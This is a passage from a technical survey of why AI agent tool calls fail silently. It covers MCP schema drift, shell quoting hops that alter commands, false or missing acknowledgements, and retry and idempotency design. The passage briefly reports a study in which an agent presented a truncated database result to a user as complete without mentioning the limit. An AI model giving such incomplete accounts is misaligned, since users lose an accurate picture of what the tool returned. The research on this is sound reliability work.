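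An ordinary MCP call does not identify the version of the tool that the model read about, so a call written for one version can run on another. To test this end to end, Kim and Kang had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol write a call that left out the recipient, then changed the default recipient while the call awaited permission. In all 12 such runs, the call went to the new default. They used test recorders throughout, so the experiments show that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs.

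Writing `private: true` explicitly avoids the GitHub problem, and a tool's author can force this by making the argument required. Neither step helps when a tool's code changes but its schema doesn't. For example, version 0.22.2 of the database tool DBHub ran a call that altered data in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call.

Kim and Kang's remedy records which version a call was written for and allows another version to run it only if the effect would be the same. In a test with six waiting calls, three of which would have become public, it completed the three safe ones and blocked the others. A rule requiring the exact original version blocked all six.

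Client software does little to warn users about such changes. For *SchemaCaps* (2026), researchers built a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. It removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the name and description. MCP's official TypeScript and Python SDKs sent a call with the new argument without comparing the two versions. The researchers also read the code for VS Code's agent mode and found that it ties approvals to the tool's name, so approval of the old version carries over to the new one.

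### Correct calls that a hop alters

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of altered calls. It defines intent-execution correspondence as a match between the executed action and the action that the model's call denotes under the tool's contract. The "intent" is whatever the call specifies, even if the model has misunderstood the user. If the call names the wrong invoice and the server pays that invoice, the execution still corresponds to the intent.

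For a shell command, the action consists of the program, its arguments in order, the operators that connect commands, the working directory, the relevant environment settings and the input. For a structured tool such as `pay_invoice`, the action is the set of argument values the tool receives. Schema drift falls outside the definition because the GitHub server receives exactly the values the model wrote.

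The call travels along a path of hops $\Pi = \langle b_1, \ldots, b_m \rangle$. If $a$ is the intended action and $r_i$ is the action that the receiver at hop $b_i$ reads, the call corresponds when $r_i = a$ at every hop. Otherwise the first divergence is

$$FD(a, \Pi) = \min\{i \mid r_i \neq a\}$$

A shell command has five hops. Suppose an agent on Windows runs `node -e 'console.log("test")'`, which asks the program Node to print a word.

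1. **Tool serialisation.** The model's interface encodes the command as JSON, and the harness decodes it.
2. **Host wrapper.** The harness adds any text of its own, such as commands that set up the session, and passes the result to a shell.
3. **Shell parse.** The shell splits the text into the program `node` and two arguments, `-e` and `console.log("test")`.
4. **Process interface.** The shell starts the program and hands it the arguments. Windows PowerShell 5.1 writes them into one line of text without protecting the inner quotation marks, so Node receives `console.log(test)`.
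5. **Target parser.** Node reads its second argument as JavaScript and looks for a variable named `test`, which doesn't exist.

The call is intact through the first three hops and first diverges at the fourth. Node will report an error in the code, which will make it look as if the model wrote the code badly.

Yang and colleagues group the changes into four mechanisms:

- **Quote consumption.** A program reads the text one time too many and uses up its quotation marks, as in the Node example.
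- **Re-expansion.** A receiver treats plain text as an instruction. A Windows batch file replaces `%PATH%` with the machine's list of program folders, and an interactive Bash shell replaces `!x` with an earlier command.
- **Truncation.** Part of the text disappears. The Windows shell `cmd.exe` ends a command at its first line break, and the runtime of Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell for Windows, cuts a quoted argument after 8,186 text units. The researchers also put Git Bash's merging of double backslashes here.
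- **Arity change.** The number of arguments changes. A file name with a space becomes two arguments, or an empty argument vanishes and the next one takes its place.

### One extra parser

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of one extra round of shell parsing. Each of the benchmark's 56 tasks requires one Bash command, such as writing a file with awkward punctuation. They ran each model's command directly, then ran the same command inside `bash -c "..."`, which adds the extra round. Commands for remote machines and containers often pass through such a layer.

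If the command `echo "two words" > out.txt` is wrapped in extra quotation marks, the first shell treats the quotation mark before `two` as the closing one. The second shell therefore runs only `echo two`, which prints a word, creates no file and reports success.

Across eight model configurations, the extra layer lowered success by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Because the researchers reused the same commands, the models can't have caused the difference. They also asked the models for new commands after telling them about the extra layer. The results for GPT-5.6-sol were:

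| What the model knew | Run directly | Run through the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the layer | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| That the layer exists | 55.4% | 91.1% |

The model adapted its commands well, but the adapted commands often failed where the layer was absent. Six of the eight configurations recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points this way, and the other two recovered none.

Escaping the command properly before inserting it, or saving it as a temporary script, restored the direct result in all 448 comparisons. Inserting commands into a JSON string without escaping caused losses of 51.8 to 66.1 points, while using a correct JSON encoder caused none. The extra parser is thus harmless if the program before it prepares its input correctly. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with dangerous characters and left out the escaping, so these losses don't indicate how often calls change in ordinary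 work.

### Observing a call without running it

To find out what happens in ordinary work, Yang and colleagues needed to examine calls that agents had already made. A transcript contains the text the model sent and the result that came back, but not what each hop received. Rerunning the calls would be unsafe because some delete files or change databases.

The researchers used witnesses instead. The harness starts the command as usual, but a witness replaces the program that would run it and only reports what it received. For Bash, they used `BASH_ENV`, a standard setting that names a file Bash reads before it runs a command. Their file reports the command and stops. By then the text has passed through the harness's wrapper, so any damage done there is visible. To observe the process interface, they replaced the real program with a small one that records its arguments. For structured tools,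 the witness records the values that reach the tool's function.

The next step is to parse the sent and received texts by the receiver's rules and compare the results to decide whether both denote the same action. Comparing the strings directly would flag harmless changes, since different strings can mean the same thing. In Bash, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` both denote the three characters `a\b`, so merging the two backslashes does no harm, but in single quotes the same merger changes the value. On a sample of 115 pairs, parsing agreed with human annotators every time, while string comparison wrongly flagged 15 of the 35 pairs whose meaning was unchanged.

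They also tested the method by trying 168 times to inject a fault at a known hop. Thirty of these attempts changed what the program received. The method identified the right hop in all 30 cases and reported no fault in the other 138.

### How often calls change in practice

The main field data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows, in 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. Yang and colleagues focus on "exposed" calls, whose text has features that might cause trouble. A Bash call is exposed if it has at least 1,000 characters, a pair of backslashes or a heredoc (a block of text embedded in a command). A PowerShell call is exposed if it passes a program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a space, a backslash or a double quotation mark.

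By this definition, 11,982 calls were exposed, and 1,199 of them (10.0%) changed on the way. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of 7,491 exposed calls (12.0%). The rate was 67.0% for calls with a pair of backslashes and 100% for calls of at least 8,000 characters.

Of the 663 calls that lost backslashes and ran before the researchers installed their repair, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without any reported error. For example, a Python script containing the folder `"C:\\new"` would arrive with `"C:\new"`, and Python would read the `\n` as a line break. The paper doesn't say how many of these wrong actions mattered to the developers. All 11 calls that were cut short before the repair failed with an error.

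The rate of changed calls depends heavily on the denominator. No calls outside the exposed group changed, so the 902 changes are 2.8% of the 32,259 Bash calls in the sessions, and 2.5% of Bash and PowerShell calls combined. These figures may be somewhat low, because the replay used the shortest wrapper that the harness generates, and a longer one caused another 231 calls to fail in the real sessions.

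The rates also vary between developers. In sessions from two outside developers on Windows, the researchers found changes in only 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 exposed calls. A single company's habits, such as writing long scripts inside commands, could account for much of the 12.0%.

The platform matters even more. All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call, but most did so only on Windows. In this table a dash means that there is no figure:

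| Harness | Changed on Windows | Changed on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 902 of 7,491 Bash calls, 125 of 2,407 PowerShell calls | None |
| Codex | 172 of 2,084 | None |
| Qwen Code | 30 of 31 | None |
| OpenCode | 12 of 99 | None |
| DeepSeek Harness | 2 of 20 | – |
| Gemini CLI | 2 of 20 | – |
| Aider | 4 of 20 | 72 |
| OpenHands | – | 34 |
| SWE-ReX | – | 13 |
| Terminus-2 | – | 186 of 245 |

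The rows aren't comparable rates, because some come from real calls and others from test inputs that the researchers chose for their difficult characters.

On Linux, a command that the harness passed to Bash as a single argument always arrived intact, including in all 161,214 Codex calls from the outside developers. Commands changed only where the harness processed them first. Terminus-2, for example, types commands into an interactive shell as a person would, so a tab triggers autocompletion and an exclamation mark can bring back an earlier command. The changes therefore come from how a harness launches commands, which happens to be worse on Windows. The study gives developers who run Claude Code or Codex on Linux little reason to worry about this kind of failure.

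Yang and colleagues tested 22 MCP servers and found that 10 changed a call. One that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash. When asked to write a file named `a:b` on Windows, a file server stored the text in a hidden part of the file `a`. The servers reported success each time.

### Repairing the path

INTACT, the repair that Yang and colleagues built, takes each call before it reaches the harness's wrapper and sends it in a form that the faulty hop can't alter. It tries to use a channel that the hop doesn't parse. Adding more quotation marks or backslashes isn't reliable, because the next program may read them differently. For Claude Code on Windows, INTACT saves the command in a file, which the shell that the harness started then reads and runs, so the working directory and settings stay the same.

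Sometimes no such channel exists. PowerShell 5.1 always joins a program's arguments into one line, so INTACT has to escape them by the receiving program's rules. The argument `print("hi")` becomes `print(\"hi\")`. If the harness's wrapper would also damage the script, INTACT encodes the whole script so the wrapper passes it on without interpreting it.

If no form of the call would get through undamaged, INTACT doesn't run it. This applies to any multi-line command under `cmd.exe`, which would stop at the first line break. INTACT returns a result to the model stating what it didn't run and why. This uses up one of the agent's steps, but the failure is reported instead of going unnoticed.

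To test the repair, the researchers replayed recorded runs with the model's actions held fixed. In 173 failed tasks, a hop had changed a call, and 137 of these (79.2%) passed with INTACT. Most of the other 36 failed because of an action that no hop had changed, or because the model had given up after a misleading error. Another 187 failed tasks had no changed call, and none of them passed with INTACT, so the repair didn't succeed by making the tasks easier.

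One launch method damaged calls at both the wrapper and the process interface. Of the 69 tasks that INTACT recovered with this method, repairing only the wrapper recovered 31. Repairing only the process interface recovered none, because the wrapper fault hid the fault at the process interface. A developer who fixes only one of two such faults and sees no improvement could easily conclude that the fix was wrong.

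Telling the model about the problem worked much less well than repairing the path. Two Qwen2.5 models did not answer significantly more multi-step questions when they were shown both the sent and the received text. This seems to conflict with QuoteBench, in which most models adapted after one sentence of warning. The results probably differ because QuoteBench used much stronger models (its weakest ones didn't adapt either), but even a strong model has to be told about a layer before it can adapt to it.

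In the company's own sessions, a version of INTACT for Claude Code rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed. It added a median of 4 milliseconds per call. A more general version, which works with several harnesses by standing in for PowerShell, added 396 milliseconds.

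## Missing and false acknowledgements

An acknowledgement is a reply that reports the result of a call to the caller. Even when a call reaches its tool exactly as the model wrote it, the agent can still be wrong about what happened if the acknowledgement is missing, is false, or confirms less than the agent assumes.

### What a reply can confirm

This problem is older than AI agents. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a receipt for every message it delivered. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain that these receipts were of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the other machine had acted on the message. That machine might crash after receiving it, so only the application at the receiving end could confirm that it had acted.

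A reply to a tool call can confirm four different things:

| The reply confirms that | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The call arrived | The payments server has the request for INV-2041 | The server may crash before paying |
| The call ran | The payment code finished without an error | The code may have skipped the payment |
| The effect persists | The bank's ledger contains the transfer | The reply may leave out details, such as a fee |
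| The result is complete | A list of unpaid invoices contains all of them | The list may become outdated |

A reply that confirms one of these doesn't necessarily confirm those below it. In MCP, for example, `"isError": false` only means that the tool reported no error.

### Replies that never arrive

In Codex issue 4337, the agent ran a shell command that started a second process and then exceeded its time limit. According to Chen and colleagues' reconstruction, the harness killed the main process, but the second process survived and kept open the pipes that carry output to the harness. The harness reads an end-of-file from a pipe only after every process that can write to the pipe has closed it, so the harness kept waiting, and the user saw an agent that was still "working".

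The harness had killed the command itself, so it already had evidence that the command was over, but it was still waiting for a signal indicating that no process could send more output. In a commit message copied in *Agent IDE*, Traut (2025) described this pattern as likely a major cause of the many reports of Codex hanging.

A lost result can also block a whole session. In Gemini-CLI issue 13292, Google's interface rejected a request because the conversation contained unequal numbers of tool calls and results. Every later prompt got the same error, presumably because the harness resent the faulty conversation each time.

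In *fix(ai-gemini): dedupe functionResponse parts by id, not name*, citizen204 (2026) describes one way the number of tool results can differ from the number of calls in another program. When the model called the same tool twice in one turn, the software that prepared the conversation for Gemini treated the second result as a duplicate and dropped it. If an agent paid two invoices this way, both payments would go through, but Gemini would reject the next request, so the model would see neither confirmation.

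Most harnesses stop waiting at a time limit, but what happens to the command then varies. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, tested eight harnesses on Linux:

| What happens at the limit | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| The command moves to the background | Claude Code (120 seconds) |
| The tool call returns | Codex (10 seconds) |
| The harness ends the command | OpenCode (120 seconds), mini-SWE-agent (30 seconds), Gemini CLI (300 idle seconds) |
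| There is no limit | Aider, Goose, Terminus 2 |

A model that reads only "timed out" can't tell whether the command is still running.

### Success without the effect

Many commands prompt the user before they act, for example to confirm that a file should be deleted. When no terminal is attached, seven of the eight harnesses close the command's input. The command then reads an end-of-file instead of an answer, and often uses a default answer.

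Yang and colleagues ran 156 such commands with closed input. Eighteen (11.5%) returned status 0, the conventional code for success, without performing the requested action. For example, `docker system prune` removed nothing, and `rm -i` left the files in place. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they normally prompt for. `ssh-keygen`, for instance, created a key with an empty passphrase.

The researchers chose commands that prompt for input, so the 11.5% doesn't apply to shell commands in general. In three public collections of agent runs, they found 1,345 calls that waited for input. Two of these collections alone contain about 2.3 million shell calls, so such waits make up well under 0.1% of calls.

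Keeping the input open replaces the false acknowledgement with a missing one. When the researchers gave the commands a terminal at which nobody typed, 123 of 125 hung. Their repair, Receipt, also keeps the input open, but it uses information from the operating system to detect what each process is waiting for and reports this to the model. They tested it with five models on tasks in which the requested action required answering a question first. Over 225 runs, false claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9 with Receipt, and completed tasks rose from 153 to 176.

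A web service may also return HTTP 200, the standard success code, after applying only some of the changes a call requested (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*). In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent records an invoice in a table. After a partial write, the invoice's row may exist but lack required fields, so a check that looks only for the row would pass.

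### Results with parts missing

At the data company Funnel, one of the agent's tools returned only a 20-row preview of each query's result. The engineering blog post *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes how the model GLM-5.2 noticed that rows were missing and kept running the same query to get them. It successfully executed one query 113 times in one such run and 254 times in another. The post recommends labeling previews clearly and detecting repeated calls.

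It is worse when an agent takes part of a result for the whole. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They define a silent failure by three conditions:

1. The tool call appears to succeed.
2. The returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
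3. Neither the agent nor the user receives adequate notice of the limitation.

The researchers had a language model read each tool's documentation and suggest possible failures. They then ran test queries through an agent and checked the results by hand for 15 databases and similar resources. They confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 arose in the resource's API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to ToolUniverse. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

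The API for EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, capped the number of results, and the agent presented the capped list as complete. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, omitted the field that identifies which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification. The agent generally told the user about explicit errors, such as a refused authorisation, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated.

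The 91 cases are 46% of the tests. Because the tests targeted suspected failures, this figure doesn't estimate how often tools fail, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Some cases fit the definition only loosely. For example, KEGG, a database of genes and biochemical pathways, has mapping tools on its website that its API lacks. That gap misleads a user only if the agent hides it.

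### Why silence says little

Suppose the harness sends a payment request and receives no reply. Let $p$ be the probability that the network loses the request and $q$ the probability that it loses the reply to a request that arrived. Assume for now that the server pays whenever it receives the request, and that the harness waits long enough for any reply to arrive.

Silence then has two possible causes. Either the request was lost, with probability $p$, or the request arrived and the reply was lost, with probability $(1-p)q$. The company has paid only in the latter case, so

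$$P(\text{effect} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{(1-p)q}{p + (1-p)q}$$

If both probabilities are 1%, the probability that the company has paid is 0.0099 / 0.0199, or about 50%. It is still about 50% if both are 0.01%. A more reliable network makes silence rarer but no more informative, because the result depends on how $p$ compares with $q$. The probability that the company has paid is 9% when $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 0.1%, and 91% when those values are swapped.

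Slow servers make it more likely that a call that timed out still ended in a payment. Suppose the request and the reply each have a 1% chance of being lost, and 3% of payments that reach the server finish only after the harness has stopped waiting. If those late payments still go through, about 80% of calls that time out end in a payment.

The timeout rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't remove this uncertainty. MCP recommends that a client cancel a timed-out request and stop waiting. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and a draft of MCP requires the server to treat any disconnection as a cancellation. But the November 2025 revision allows the server to ignore a cancellation if it has already finished the work. A server that does cancel should send no response, and the client should ignore any response that arrives late. After cancelling `pay_invoice`,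 the harness therefore still doesn't know whether the money moved, and it should disregard even a late "Paid" response.

### Events and observations

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, developed a way to describe these situations precisely. Their effect history records what happened in the outside world separately from what the harness observed. Its main entries are:

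- `attempt(a, l)`: the harness makes attempt `a` at the logical operation `l`, such as paying INV-2041.
- `externalize(a, e)`: attempt `a` produces effect `e` in the world.
- `observe(a, s)`: the harness holds the outcome of `a` to be confirmed, failed or unknown.
- `commit(w)` or `abort(w)`: the workflow `w` ends. A commit asserts that certain required operations took effect.

"Unknown" describes only the harness's state, because the payment itself either happened or didn't. The paper lists eight anomalies, or patterns that a safe history must not contain. Three result from acting on an unknown outcome.

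**Duplicated effect (A1).** The harness repeats a payment that had already gone through:

```
attempt(a1, pay INV-2041)
externalize(a1, e1)         the bank transfers 1,250 euros
observe(a1, unknown)        the reply never arrives
attempt(a2, pay INV-2041)
externalize(a2, e2)         the bank transfers 1,250 euros again
```

**Missing committed effect (A2).** This time the payment request never reaches the bank, so the supplier isn't paid. The harness observes `unknown`, treats the payment as successful and commits the order. The history contains `commit(order)` but no `externalize` entry for the payment.

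**Orphaned compensation (A3).** The harness receives `unknown` and requests a refund as a precaution. If there was no payment, the company receives money it isn't owed. Trofimov and Novikov count the refund request as a violation even if the payment did go through, because the harness made the request while the outcome was still unknown. The anomaly doesn't occur if the refund tool itself looks for the payment and refunds only what it finds.

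A false acknowledgement can lead to the same end state as A2. If the server replies "Paid" without paying, the harness observes `confirmed` and commits the order. A safeguard that checks only unknown outcomes would miss this case.

The other five anomalies can occur even when the harness knows the outcome of every call:

| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompensated residue (A4): an aborted workflow leaves an effect behind | The agent cancels a trip but can't return the plane ticket | A way to undo the effect or hold it back |
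| Premature externalization (A5): an effect happens before the workflow's outcome is settled | A company sends a job offer, then denies approval for it | A preview or a temporary hold |
| Contaminated speculation (A6): a committed effect depends on one that doesn't survive | Invitations name a room whose reservation another branch cancels | Tracking which effects depend on which, and delaying the commit |
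| Conflicting externalization (A7): independent workflows change a shared resource, and the order matters | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to one file | Coordination at the shared resource |
| Phantom compensation (A8): an outsider's reaction outlasts the effect that caused it | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

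Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but have not proved, that the catalogue covers every kind of lost control their model can represent. They deliberately exclude some failures, such as an agent booking the wrong city or a developer wrongly declaring a tool reversible.

### Why the tool has to help

The paper's main claim about unknown outcomes is that no protocol can settle them safely without help from the tool. "Settle" here means that the workflow reaches an end, and "safely" means that it does so without any of the anomalies A1 to A4. The argument has four premises:

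1. After some calls, the harness has made the same observations whether or not the effect occurred.
2. The tool provides nothing that would reveal the outcome or make a repeated call harmless.
3. A protocol chooses its next step from what the harness has observed, so it does the same thing in both cases.
4. To end the workflow, the harness has to repeat the call, assume success, compensate, or abort without compensating.

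Each option in the fourth premise goes wrong in at least one case:

| What the harness does | If the bank has paid | If the bank has not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pays again | The supplier receives the money twice (A1) | Correct |
| Records the invoice as paid | Correct | The supplier gets nothing (A2) |
| Requests a refund | The refund cancels the payment, but only by luck (A3) | The refund has no payment behind it (A3) |
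| Aborts without a refund | The payment survives the aborted order (A4) | Correct |

Every protocol that always ends the workflow therefore risks an anomaly. Choosing at random doesn't help, because each option is wrong in one of the two cases. Trofimov and Novikov leave a formal proof to future work, but the argument is short and I can't find a gap in it if the premises hold.

 Its practical weight rests on the second premise, because a tool can help in two ways.

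Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, expresses both ways in one condition. Let $\Gamma(h)$ be what the agent can observe after a history $h$, and $A(h)$ the set of next steps that are safe after it. The agent is stuck if two histories $h$ and $h'$ satisfy

$$\Gamma(h) = \Gamma(h') \quad \text{and} \quad A(h) \cap A(h') = \varnothing$$

A status query lets the agent find out whether the request or the reply was lost. An idempotency key lets the server recognise a repeated payment, so the agent can safely retry in either case. A stronger model can't distinguish the two cases or make a retry safe by reasoning alone. It may guess well, for instance if it knows that this network loses far more requests than replies, but it can't guarantee the right step.

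It is unclear how often real tools support idempotency keys or status queries. Trofimov and Novikov collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers but didn't test how the tools behave. MCP's standard annotations include a hint that a call is safe to repeat, but no field for an idempotency key or a status query. A tool can still offer these through its own arguments.

The paper also describes three limits that have nothing to do with lost replies:

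- If two workflows make conflicting changes that nobody can undo, no general method can repair the result afterwards. Something has to put the changes in order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has reacted to an effect, undoing the effect doesn't undo the reaction.
- Software above the tools can't make several irreversible effects happen all together or not at all. If an agent has to pay two suppliers through different banks, it may crash between the payments. Avoiding this requires both banks to support a step in which they prepare a payment before committing to it.

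### Two generals and the end-to-end argument

The two generals problem is a classic result about unreliable communication. Two generals will win only if they attack together, but they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general sends a time for the attack and needs a confirmation. The other confirms but doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so it needs a confirmation too.

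No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose a plan did guarantee one, using the fewest possible messages. The general who sends the last message attacks whether or not it arrives, because no further message comes back. The other general must therefore attack even without receiving it. The plan would then still work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest possible.

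The same regress affects tool calls. MCP's tasks feature returns a handle that the client can later use to check a job's status. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the handle itself can get lost on the way back, which leaves the client not knowing whether its original request started the job.

The agent's problem is easier than that of the generals, though, who have to act together and so each need to know what the other knows. The harness only has to find out what the bank did, and the bank doesn't need confirmation that it has. If the bank files the payment under an identifier that the harness chose before sending the request, the harness can repeat its query until an answer gets through, but how long this will take is unpredictable.

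Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument is that such a check belongs in the applications at the two ends, because the communication system between them can't completely provide some functions without their knowledge and help. At MIT, a network checked data for errors on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its own memory, which those checks didn't cover. The swaps corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

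The argument also applies to duplicates. A network can discard duplicates that it creates by accident, but it treats an application's retry as a new message. Likewise, a repeated `pay_invoice` call looks new to an MCP server if it arrives under a new request number.

Saltzer and colleagues call their end-to-end argument a guideline and stress that designers have to identify the ends carefully. For example, the payments server is not the end of the `pay_invoice` call if it only queues transfers that the bank carries out overnight. In that case its "Paid" reply, like an ARPANET receipt, confirms that the request arrived but not that it was carried out.

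### Waiting or asking a person

The harness could wait instead of deciding at once, or leave the matter to the clerk. Saltzer and colleagues cite airline reservation agents, who keep trying until the system confirms or refuses a booking, as a reason not to build elaborate recovery into the lower levels.

The argument rules out only protocols that always end the workflow, so waiting is still an option. If the invoice is due in 30 days, it is sensible to leave the order open overnight. But once the harness has closed the response stream, waiting alone won't show whether the payment went through, so a person or program has to check afterwards.

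A check can also come too early. Mansoor and colleagues note that some systems return old data for a while after a change, so the harness might find no record of a payment that went through and pay again. Their checking procedure can therefore return "unknown" as well as true or false. Waiting solves this problem if the payments system guarantees that every payment becomes visible within a set time, such as ten minutes. That guarantee is part of the tool's contract, so this solution still depends on the tool.

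A clerk who sees only the timeout has no more information than the harness. The clerk can get the missing evidence from the company's bank statement or by phoning the supplier, but this takes time. If requests and replies are each lost 1% of the time, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day will leave about 199 of them for someone to check. A clerk who pays again without checking can cause a duplicate payment, just as the harness can.

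## Retries, duplicate effects and recovery

When a call goes unanswered, the simplest response is to send it again. This works if the fault was temporary and the tool hadn't acted yet. After other faults, the call may fail in the same way or repeat an effect:

| What went wrong | What sending the same call again does |
|---|---|
| The network lost the request, or the server was briefly overloaded | Usually cures the failure |
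| The network lost the reply to a call that only reads data | Cures the failure at the cost of some time |
| The network lost the reply to a payment | Gets an acknowledgement, but may pay twice |
| The tool made only some of the changes | Helps only if the tool can skip the changes it already made |
| The call is malformed, or the agent lacks permission | Produces the same error |
| A hop altered the call | Usually alters it again |
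| The tool reported success without acting | Might help, but no error prompts a retry |

### How many duplicates to expect

Suppose the payments server pays every time it receives the request, the network loses each reply with probability $q$, and the harness retries until it gets an acknowledgement. The first payment is certain. A second follows if the first reply is lost, a third if the second reply is lost too, and so on. The expected number of payments per invoice is

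$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

The server pays an invoice exactly once with probability $1-q$, so the probability of at least one duplicate among $n$ invoices is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A batch of 50 invoices has a 39.5% chance of containing a duplicate if $q$ is 1%, and a 4.9% chance if $q$ is 0.1%. Lost requests don't change these figures, because they add attempts but no payments.

When $q$ = 1%, limiting retries barely reduces duplicate payments, because nearly all of them come from the first retry. Allowing only one retry lowers the expected number of payments from 1.0101 to 1.01.

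The formulas assume that losses are independent, but real losses tend to cluster. Suppose a fault blocks the server's replies for ten minutes while the server keeps making payments. A harness that retries every 30 seconds would pay one invoice 20 times during the fault. If it waited 30 seconds before the first retry and doubled the wait after each attempt, it would pay five times. For a given average loss rate, clustering makes a batch more likely to have no duplicates, but a batch that does have them can have many more.

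### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it doesn't add to its effect. In slides for an MCP Dev Summit talk, Munjal contrasts `set_quantity(7)`, which is idempotent, with `increment()`, which isn't. Retrying `set_quantity(7)` can still do harm if a colleague changes the quantity to 9 between the two attempts, because the retry sets it back to 7. Munjal therefore also recommends version numbers, so that a server can refuse a change based on outdated information.

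A payment isn't idempotent by nature, so the caller has to tell the server that a call is a repeat. It does this with an idempotency key, a unique string that stands for one intended effect. For INV-2041, it works like this:

1. The harness generates a key before the first attempt and saves it with the call.
2. The harness sends the call and the key to the server.
3. The server finds no record of the key, so it makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
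4. The network loses the reply.
5. The harness sends the call again with the saved key.
6. The server finds the key, skips the payment and returns the stored result, "Paid. Reference P-883."

The third step can go wrong if the server crashes partway through. If the server pays and then crashes before it stores the key, the retry pays again. If it stores the key first and crashes before paying, it may treat the unpaid invoice as paid on the retry. When the effect is a change in the server's own database, the server can avoid both problems by saving the effect and the key in one transaction. A bank transfer happens outside that database, so the server has to pass the key on to the bank, and the bank has to use it to avoid repeating the transfer.

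Developers also have to choose how long the server keeps keys, because a retry that arrives after its key has been deleted looks like a new payment. If a known key arrives with different arguments, the server should refuse the call, since it can't determine which set of arguments is correct.

### When the model rewrites the call

The key has to belong to the logical operation, which here is paying INV-2041, and not to the text of one call. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the call:

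$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action type}, \text{payload}, \text{time window})$$

This works if the harness resends the same call within the same time window. But after a timeout, a model may rewrite the call with the payment note "Invoice INV-2041" instead of "INV-2041". The changed payload produces a different key, so the server pays twice. A retry in the next time window also gets a new key and causes a second payment. The formula can also block legitimate calls. If the agent owes one customer two refunds of 20 euros and makes identical calls within one window, both calls get the same key and the server drops the second refund.

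A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request ID can't serve as a key either, because the protocol requires a new ID even when the client resubmits the original call with information the server asked for.

The invoice number would be a better basis for the key, but a schema doesn't mark which argument identifies the operation. If the tool takes the key as an ordinary argument, the model has to copy it correctly on every retry. The harness can assign the key instead, but when the model writes a new call, the harness still has to work out whether it is a retry or a second payment. One cautious rule is to hold any new payment to a supplier while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown.

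### Suppressing duplicates is not recovery

A server that honours idempotency keys pays INV-2041 at most once. A harness that restarts after a crash still has to check with the target system whether the payment happened, which is called reconciliation. Recovery also requires bringing the work to a correct end. If the bank hasn't paid, for example, someone still has to pay the supplier.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these properties separately in November 2026. The study compares four versions of a runtime, the part of the harness that carries out tool calls, with three ablations, which are copies of the full version with one group of features removed:

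| Version | What it does |
|---|---|
| B0 | Runs every action, even without valid authorisation, and keeps no durable record |
| B1 | Refuses actions without valid authorisation |
| B2 | Does the same, with durable authorisation records and an ordinary log |
| B3, the full runtime | Adds a ledger, idempotency keys, reconciliation and sealed evidence |
| A1 | B3 without the ledger |
| A2 | B3 without reconciliation |
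| A3 | B3 without sealed evidence |

The ledger is a durable record in which the runtime reserves each action before sending it and marks it complete afterwards. The sealed evidence is a history of actions that the runtime signs so that it can detect tampering.

Xu injected ten classes of fault:

| Stage | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the effect | Invalid authorisation; crash after the ledger reserves the action; crash while the action is in flight |
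| After the effect | Lost or delayed reply; crash before the ledger records completion; failure to write the evidence; failure to write the completion |
| Other | Pause or hard stop; repeated delivery of the same action; tampering with the evidence |

Xu recorded 96 responses from two models to 24 constructed cases, then replayed the same responses for every version so that the models couldn't cause any difference between versions. Each action appended an alert, created or updated a ticket, or changed a case's state. The target recorded effects separately from the runtime's ledger.

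Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, 4,000 of them without faults. The counts below are per platform and were identical on both:

| Outcome | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 in B0 |
| Repeated effect | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of B0, B1 and B2 |
| Effect without a final ledger entry | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
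| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Ambiguous outcome after a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Detected tampering | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 without sealed evidence |

A system can prevent duplicate effects and still be unable to determine whether an effect occurred. The version without reconciliation repeated no effects in 200 trials, but it couldn't determine the outcome after any of the 100 crashes that followed an effect.

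Part of that result comes from the runtime's rule of reporting an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending it. If the runtime had resent the call with the same key, and the target had returned the stored result of the original call, the runtime could have determined the outcome. A key can therefore support recovery only if the harness still has it and the target returns the original result.

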